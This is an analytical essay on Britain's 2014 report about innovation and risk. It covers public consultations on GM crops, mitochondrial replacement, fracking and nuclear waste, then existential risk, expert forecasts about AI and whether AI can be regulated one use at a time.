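*GM Nation?* came too late to be truly upstream, because American farmers had been growing GM crops commercially since 1996 and British campaigners had fought over them for years. Supporters of early dialogue can therefore blame the debate's timing. In March 2004 the government conditionally approved one GM maize, but its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic.

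### Mitochondrial replacement

Walport and Craig's model of good practice is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in Britain. In the evidence volume, Lisa Jardine, who chaired the HFEA until January 2014, describes how it consulted on mitochondrial replacement.

Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, incurable disease. Doctors can prevent a mother from passing them on by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. Newspapers called the resulting children "three-parent babies". The law banned the treatment, but since 2008 it had let ministers lift the ban through regulations once they were satisfied that the technique was safe and effective enough.

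In 2011 ministers asked the HFEA to convene an expert panel, which found no evidence that the methods were unsafe but asked for more experiments. The following year the HFEA also ran a public consultation with five strands:

- **Workshops:** 30 people in each of Newcastle, Cardiff and London, recruited from a range of backgrounds, met twice to learn about the treatment and discuss it.
- **Survey:** interviewers questioned just under 1,000 people at 175 randomly chosen locations, with quotas to match the population.
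- **Open meetings:** 53 people in London and 39 in Manchester heard speakers with different views.
- **Patient group:** six people affected by mitochondrial disease, directly or through others, discussed it in depth.
- **Questionnaire:** anyone could respond, and the HFEA received 1,836 replies.

The HFEA told ministers that the treatment had general support if it was safe enough and properly regulated. Jardine writes that experts and the public moved from anxiety to clear support over the consultation, mainly, they said, because a trusted regulator would oversee each case. She admits that she had not expected such a favourable result.

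Jardine was judging her own organisation's work, and her claim that opinion moved goes beyond some of the evidence. A single survey can't show change, and the workshops, which could show it, included only 90 people. When the Department of Health consulted on draft regulations in 2014, about 1,150 respondents opposed them and about 700 supported them. As with *GM Nation?*, people with strong objections had more reason to respond. The HFEA had the advantage of being able to compare self-selected replies with a representative survey and with the views of people who had spent time on the subject.

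The consultation didn't end the dispute. In September 2014 the Conservative MP Fiona Bruce led a Commons debate calling for a delay until scientists had done more safety research. This frustrated Jardine, who had spent years explaining that science can't offer certainty. But she thought speakers on both sides were much better informed than they would have been three years earlier. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords then approved them by 280 to 48.

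Jardine expected Britain to be the first country to offer the treatment, but a US-based team treated a woman in Mexico first and announced her son's birth in 2016. The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017, and in July 2025 the clinic's doctors reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, none of whom had signs of mitochondrial disease. Faulty DNA ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood, well below the levels that usually cause illness. This is encouraging, but eight children are too few to establish safety. Even if none of them ever develops the disease, the true rate among children born this way could be as high as 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

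### Fracking

Fracking companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to crack it and release gas. The evidence volume includes three views on fracking. Stephen Elliott of the Chemical Industries Association wanted British shale gas as a fuel and raw material, because British chemical companies were paying over three times as much for gas as American ones. Harry Huyton of the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) was concerned about water shortages, pollution and damage to habitats. Robert Mair, a Cambridge engineer, summarised a 2012 review by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which found that badly built wells were a bigger threat to drinking water than the fracturing itself.

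Huyton and Mair disagreed less about the engineering than the public argument would suggest. Both thought good regulation could manage the risks, though Huyton believed Britain didn't yet have it. He objected mainly to the choice of options. In its environmental assessment, the government had considered keeping drillers out of the most ecologically vulnerable places, but rejected this because it aimed to explore the country's oil and gas comprehensively. A consultation on the government's plan could not settle whether that aim was right.

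Two tremors near Blackpool in 2011, of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5, had already led to a temporary halt to fracking. The 2012 review judged it very unlikely that fracking would ever cause a tremor above magnitude 3, and Mair added that the effects would feel no worse than a passing lorry. In August 2019, fracking near Blackpool caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9. Ground movement increases tenfold with each whole step in magnitude, so this tremor shook the ground about four times as much as the larger one in 2011. It was still within the review's forecast, but some residents reported cracked plaster, which is more damage than a passing lorry usually causes.

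The government halted fracking in England that November, after the industry's regulator found that it could not reliably predict the size or likelihood of tremors. Liz Truss's government lifted the halt in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak's restored it the next month. Both reversals came from leadership elections in the governing party, not new evidence about tremors.

The halt is a policy, not a law, as Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* points out, so a later government could lift it again. Reform UK has said it wants to drill. On 4 November 2026 the government published legislation intended to block fracking permanently, according to Holder's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026). But in September it had refused to ban methods that use less fluid, as Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) reports. Campaigners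 call this a loophole, and 350.org's *Ban fracking* says companies are trying to use it in Yorkshire.

### Radioactive waste

Britain has decades' worth of radioactive waste and no permanent place to put it. The plan is to bury the most dangerous material up to a kilometre underground. An earlier search for a site collapsed in January 2013 when Cumbria County Council withdrew, although two borough councils in the area wanted to continue. The government's 2014 White Paper made consent the basis of a new search. Communities would volunteer, receive investment and independent advice, and face no deadline. Nobody could build the facility without a test of public support.

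O'Riordan thought this came close to the wider conversation he wanted, but he did not assume it would succeed. He suggested a levy on each unit of waste, paid into a fund that the community would run for future generations. He expected fracking to be harder to settle by the same procedure because it raised a deeper conflict over energy, climate and landscape.

Twelve years later, the search has not produced a site. According to nuclear-news' *Protest to be held at Calderbridge nuclear waste meeting* (2026), the only areas still under consideration are Mid Copeland and South Copeland in west Cumbria, where community partnerships formed in 2021. nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026) attributes the loss of three other areas to local opposition, but Nuclear Waste Services, the public body in charge, rejected one of them, Allerdale, because it had too little suitable rock. Lincolnshire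 County Council withdrew another in 2025.

The remaining areas lie close to Sellafield, where most of the waste already is. This fits Petts's observation that people tend to be more tolerant of nuclear facilities where the industry already supports the local economy. Even there, environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership in July 2026 (Cavanagh, 2026, *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*). Nuclear Waste Services has told the energy secretary, who must decide whether to pay for detailed investigation, that the rock beneath the seabed off Copeland could be suitable. *What next for UK’s nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) gives a cost of £20 billion to £53 billion in 2017–18 prices and a possible opening in the 2050s. Disposal of the existing waste might continue until 2150 (Cavanagh, 2026, *Uncertainty over West Cumbria nuclear waste plan continues*).

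A consent-based process has to let communities leave, and Lincolnshire's withdrawal shows that Britain's does. Canada began a similar search in 2010 with 22 interested communities and chose a site in Ontario in November 2024, with the agreement of the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. Britain has not yet held its test of public support, so it is too early to call the process a failure, and nobody knows whether years of discussion have made agreement more likely.

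### Method or circumstances

The main disagreement is about why the HFEA succeeded. Jardine credits its careful consultation. But the HFEA also had advantages that the organisers of *GM Nation?* lacked. It had regulated a sensitive field since 1991, the proposal covered one narrow use, and the families who stood to benefit could explain how the disease had affected them. The GM debate involved large seed companies and a technology with many possible uses, and shoppers had little to gain from the first products. The HFEA's success also fits Tait's argument that discussion is likely to go better once a technology has a definite application.

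Petts compares two nearby counties, Hampshire and East Sussex, where the same waste company consulted residents about incinerators that generate energy. In Hampshire, politicians supported the technology and the public had already discussed at length whether it was needed. In East Sussex neither was true, and the company found it harder to engage with people. The company's methods therefore cannot explain the whole difference. Hampshire's earlier discussion was also a form of dialogue, so the comparison supports starting dialogue before anyone has proposed a particular plant.

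France has used the same public debate procedure for very different subjects. An independent commission runs a debate of about four months, treats all participants equally and takes no side. The developer must then say publicly whether and how the project will change. Auverlot and colleagues count more than 70 such debates and consider them a success for roads, railways and power lines. One led to a complete rethink of a rail link between Paris and Charles de Gaulle airport. When the commission held a debate on nanotechnology in 2009, opponents disrupted it. In 2013, opponents of a radioactive waste site at Bure blocked the first two meetings, and the commission cancelled all 14 it had planned. It continued the debate through smaller local meetings, online debates and a citizens' conference. A fair procedure was evidently not enough to win the cooperation of opponents who saw taking part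 as a concession.

These comparisons cannot measure how much dialogue contributes. The report uses cases chosen because they were instructive, which favours dramatic successes and failures over consultations that changed little. The cases also differ in several ways at once. The HFEA consultation combined a careful method with a trusted regulator, a narrow use and identifiable patients, so its success does not show which mattered most. A better test would be a similarly careful consultation on a technology with no obvious beneficiaries, or a poor one on a treatment that patients badly wanted.

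The HFEA's case shows that a country can reach a lasting decision on a deeply contested technology without everyone agreeing. It also suggests that the method is hard to separate from trust in the regulator, because people trusted the HFEA partly for how it had behaved over two decades. Another regulator could copy the five strands of its public dialogue within a year, but earning the same trust would take much longer.

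## Risks to human survival, artificial intelligence and the report's later use

The HFEA could license one clinic, follow the first children and withdraw its permission if they fell ill. Governments manage most new technology this way, by allowing limited use and correcting mistakes. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, the tenth chapter of the evidence volume, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord (2014) argue that a few technologies could cause a disaster that leaves nobody to correct the mistake. They ask governments to study the dangers of engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI) and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate.

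### Pandora's box

Walport and Craig urge caution about the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. They answer that people opened the box when they discovered fire and learned to work stone and metal. They also accept, citing Beckstead and Ord, that governments must constantly scan the horizon for high-impact events that are conceivable but for which there is little evidence.

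The history of fire is weak evidence about the technologies in the tenth chapter, because neither fire nor tools made of stone or bronze could have killed everyone. A fire that got out of control destroyed a village or a forest, and people elsewhere could learn from it.

Walport and Craig go no further than horizon scanning. None of their calls for action deals with existential risk, and they never mention AI. They could have asked departments to add such risks to the National Risk Register. They suggest that countries should make joint decisions about technologies whose use in one country creates risks for another, and geoengineering is their clearest example. However, their international recommendations cover only scientific advice and cooperation within Europe.

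### The odds of natural extinction

Beckstead and Ord share Walport's view of most innovation. Over 150 years, average British incomes rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy rose from about 40 to 80, and these figures already include the harm from accidents and side effects. But they give no indication of the risk of a rare disaster that has not happened yet.

An existential risk, in their definition, is one that could end in human extinction or in a permanent, severe loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are natural examples. Beckstead and Ord argue that natural risks must be small, because humans have survived them for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of lasting that long would be

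(499/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8 per cent.

*Homo erectus*, which they call our closest ancestor, lasted about 18,000 centuries. With a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, the chance of that would be

(4,999/5,000)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 per cent.

The chapter gives "less than 2%" for both, which is a small error. The chance of surviving 18,000 centuries falls below 2 per cent only when the risk exceeds about 1 in 4,600 per century. The correction doesn't affect the argument. The median mammal species lasts about 2.2 million years, which implies an even lower risk of roughly 1 in 32,000 per century if the danger is constant.

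One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, since nobody would be here to do it if humans had died out 100,000 years ago. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. If natural risk were high, most people who ever did the calculation would belong to young species, so a record of 2,000 centuries would still be surprising. Evidence from the lifespans of other mammals is also less open to the objection, because people can count extinct species as well as living ones.

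Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall examined the objection in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019) and concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to change the result. They put the natural risk of extinction almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which is about 1 in 870 per century.

Nobody can do the same calculation for human-made risks, because the record is too short. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. Even if they carried a 1 in 10 risk of extinction per century, humanity would have had a 93 per cent chance of surviving until 2014. Beckstead and Ord cite John F. Kennedy, who thought the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and even. That was one man's impression, and it concerned war, which some people would probably have survived. His estimate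 makes a human-made risk well above 1 in 500 plausible, but the risk can't be calculated from it.

The survival record also provides little evidence about the other half of the definition, the loss of humanity's potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the most popular definitions of existential risk as "techno-utopian" because they depend on a particular vision of the long-term future. A government that adopted the definition would have to decide which futures are desirable, and Walport would leave that kind of judgement to politicians.

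### Why trial and error may fail

Engineered pathogens are the chapter's most concrete example. Natural selection limits how deadly a disease becomes, because a virus that kills all its hosts cannot go on spreading, but scientists can remove that limit. In 2001 Australian researchers altered mousepox, which does not normally kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even in mice immune to the original virus. By 2003 Mark Buller's team had raised the rate to 100 per cent, though it also found treatments.

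Other researchers adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. They said such work helped with vaccines and surveillance. Critics doubted this, partly because laboratories take a long time to collect and sequence wild flu samples. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 and ordered a new one in May 2025. Beckstead and Ord acknowledged that, when they wrote, natural pandemics were the greater threat.

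Regulators usually learn from accidents, as they did from thalidomide. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again, so Beckstead and Ord want governments to investigate such risks while the evidence is still speculative. They add that even a tiny probability matters because the stakes are so high. In a world of 7 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

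This reasoning needs a limit, because someone can imagine a one-in-a-million route to disaster for almost any technology. The chapter restricts it to risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility" but doesn't explain how much is sufficient. Without a threshold, the argument comes close to the strict version of precaution that would rule out every action. Walport's horizon scanning avoids this problem because it costs little, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on the findings.

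Reducing the risk of human extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits no matter who pays, so markets and individual governments have too little reason to act. Suppose a programme costs Britain £2 billion and prevents £100 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. Britain has less than 1 per cent of that population, so its share of the benefit is under £1 billion. A government that considers only its own citizens will not pay, although the world would gain fifty times the cost. Future generations also have no vote, and a single country that refuses to cooperate may undo what the others achieve.

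Beckstead and Ord therefore expect too little regulation, whereas Walport fears too much. In their view, regulators and industries bear the burden of new rules, while the benefits are widely spread and mostly invisible. People harmed by a bad drug can complain, but an extinction would leave no one to complain, and regulators get no credit for preventing a catastrophe. The same government could easily be too strict with medicines and too lax with dangerous pathogens.

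### Geoengineering

Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, contributed a case study on geoengineering to the chapter. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, and adding iron to the ocean could make plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Both methods were feasible or nearly feasible, but their effects on the climate and sea life were poorly understood.

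A country considering geoengineering could follow much of Walport's advice by judging a specific use, comparing it with alternatives, and weighing the harm of inaction, since the planet would keep warming. But the main uncertainty is how the technology would affect the world's climate, and small trials can't resolve that. A trial large enough to do so would amount to using the technology. Stopping could also be dangerous, because the warming that the particles had masked might return suddenly.

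Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also warned that one nation, or even a wealthy individual, could start geoengineering alone. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government announced a ban the following January. The amount was far too small to affect the climate, but the episode supports their point that very few people are needed to start.

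They considered geoengineering unusual because governments can decline to use it. Companies have strong commercial reasons to develop AI and synthetic biology, so the realistic task is to steer that development away from disaster. This is close to Stirling's view of precaution.

### The evidence on AI in 2014

When Beckstead and Ord wrote, AI with general abilities existed only in very primitive forms. They relied on a survey and a panel for expert opinion, but didn't completely trust either.

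In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied. Their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. On average, they put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, at 8 per cent.

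The chapter attributes the 8 per cent to "the median respondent", but Müller and Bostrom report it as a mean. If 25 of the 29 had answered 1 per cent and the other four 52 per cent, the mean would be 8 per cent and the median 1 per cent, so the figure doesn't show that many of these researchers saw a far from negligible risk, as the chapter claims.

Using the most-cited researchers was still a cautious choice, because the mean probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 18 per cent across all 170 people who answered the survey. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), pointed out that the largest group, with 72 replies, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). That group's mean was 24 per cent.

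Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the most-cited researchers who had not replied, and the two who then did so expected such machines earlier than the rest of their group. Two replies are too few to show whether the majority who didn't reply were more sceptical. The respondents had trouble predicting which approaches would bring progress. Only 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, as one of the most promising, while 48 per cent chose cognitive science.

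The panel of leading researchers met in February 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel's members doubted that computers would design ever more intelligent computers in an "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. They wanted scientists to reassure the public, but also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. A separate subgroup worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malicious software, and advised researchers to prepare before anyone tried it.

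Beckstead and Ord objected that the panel had included nobody who shared the concerns it dismissed and had not explained its scepticism. They were almost as wary of the survey, because AI researchers are not experts in forecasting social change and 71 of the 100 surveyed had not replied. They concluded only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk. This is a good reason to study AI, but much too weak a reason to restrict it.

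Selman said in *Intelligence Explosion* that five years after the panel's reassurance, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 2 per cent in a 2019 survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues describe in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

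By late 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies expected AGI within a few years. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but researchers' forecasts had also been shifting to earlier dates, and the dates predicted in 2013 now look late. These forecasts don't show how dangerous AGI would be.

### Can governments regulate AI one use at a time?

Walport's rule about specific uses works well for much of AI. A program that reads X-rays and one that sorts job applications can cause different kinds of harm, and the regulators of medicine and employment already know their fields. A white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (March 2023) was based on a similar idea. Nuthi (2023) explains in *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* that the white paper made the rules proportionate to the risks of each sector's use of AI. In an earlier policy paper, reproduced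 in Hogan Lovells' *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, the government asked regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than "hypothetical" ones.

The advantage of this approach is that harmless uses don't face the restrictions meant for dangerous ones. A law that treated AI as hazardous in itself could repeat the mistake that Baulcombe saw in the EU's rules for GM crops.

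A general system is hard to regulate sector by sector because it can read X-rays, sort applications and do many other jobs. Suppose a flaw causes serious harm once in every 10 million conversations. A hospital that holds 10,000 conversations a year with the system would expect to see the harm once in a thousand years, so its regulator would probably find nothing wrong. But if people everywhere hold a billion conversations a day, the flaw would cause serious harm about 100 times a day. Someone therefore has to collect reports from every sector and have the power to make the developer fix the system. Even then, a company can't recall copies of a system it has published for anyone to download.

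The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told MPs in its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* submission that extreme risks might require more anticipatory regulation that cuts across sectors. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones argues in *AI regulation does not stifle innovation* (2025) that AI differs from earlier technologies, partly because it is potentially more autonomous. The government has also become less dismissive of hypothetical risks. In December 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligent AI "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She pointed to the AI Security Institute, whose job is to gather evidence.

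The right approach depends on whether the worst failures would give enough warning, and nobody has yet shown whether they would. The invented flaw does a great deal of harm, but each case is limited, and a developer could learn from the first few. If the most dangerous failures also begin with small ones, governments can keep correcting mistakes as Walport would like, provided someone looks at all the uses together. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, someone must test the general system before its release.

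Part of Walport's rule applies either way. A regulator can ask whether a particular model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, and whether its safeguards would stop them. These questions are as specific as "what gene?" and "for what purpose?", though they concern what the model can do rather than what its maker intends. The EU's AI Act already combines rules for particular uses, such as recruitment, with separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. In February 2024 the British government said that the most capable general systems might eventually need binding rules of their own. Testing a model for specific dangers can still miss an ability nobody thought to look for, which Stirling would class as ignorance.

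### Who has used the report

The clearest record of the report's use in this field comes from existential-risk researchers and their institutions. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead worked, and the Oxford Martin School, where Ord worked, both announced the chapter as a contribution to the Chief Scientific Adviser's report. These announcements are evidence that the chapter was publicised, but not that it influenced policy. Official recognition was valuable to the field because its reputation was doubtful. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls saying in 2012 that people saw some of its subjects as "a bit flakey".

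The same circle of researchers has often given evidence to Parliament. Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute later advised MPs on the National Risk Register. The researchers kept making their case, but these submissions don't show that the 2014 report helped them to win it. The report's clearest connection with a parliamentary inquiry is still the one on GM crops, where Walport himself gave evidence. Tait later developed a framework for "proportionate and adaptive governance", which continues the argument of her chapter but is not independent evidence of the report's influence.

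There is little evidence that the 2014 report influenced government AI policy, and what exists is mostly similarity. The Government Office for Science published an introduction to AI for policymakers in 2016, while Walport still headed it. Its *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though it added that many experts considered this very unlikely. Beckstead and Ord had reached almost the same cautious conclusion nine years earlier, but officials could easily have reached it without them.

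The 2023 white paper resembles Walport's report in that it judges uses of technology and raises concerns about lost benefits, but it has a much closer source in a review of digital regulation by Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, which the government published the same month. Lord Willetts, who chairs the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, has since complained that regulators focus on narrow risks and struggle to assess wider benefits, according to King's College London's *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth*. Walport had made nearly the same complaint, but economists had been making it about drug regulators since the 1970s.
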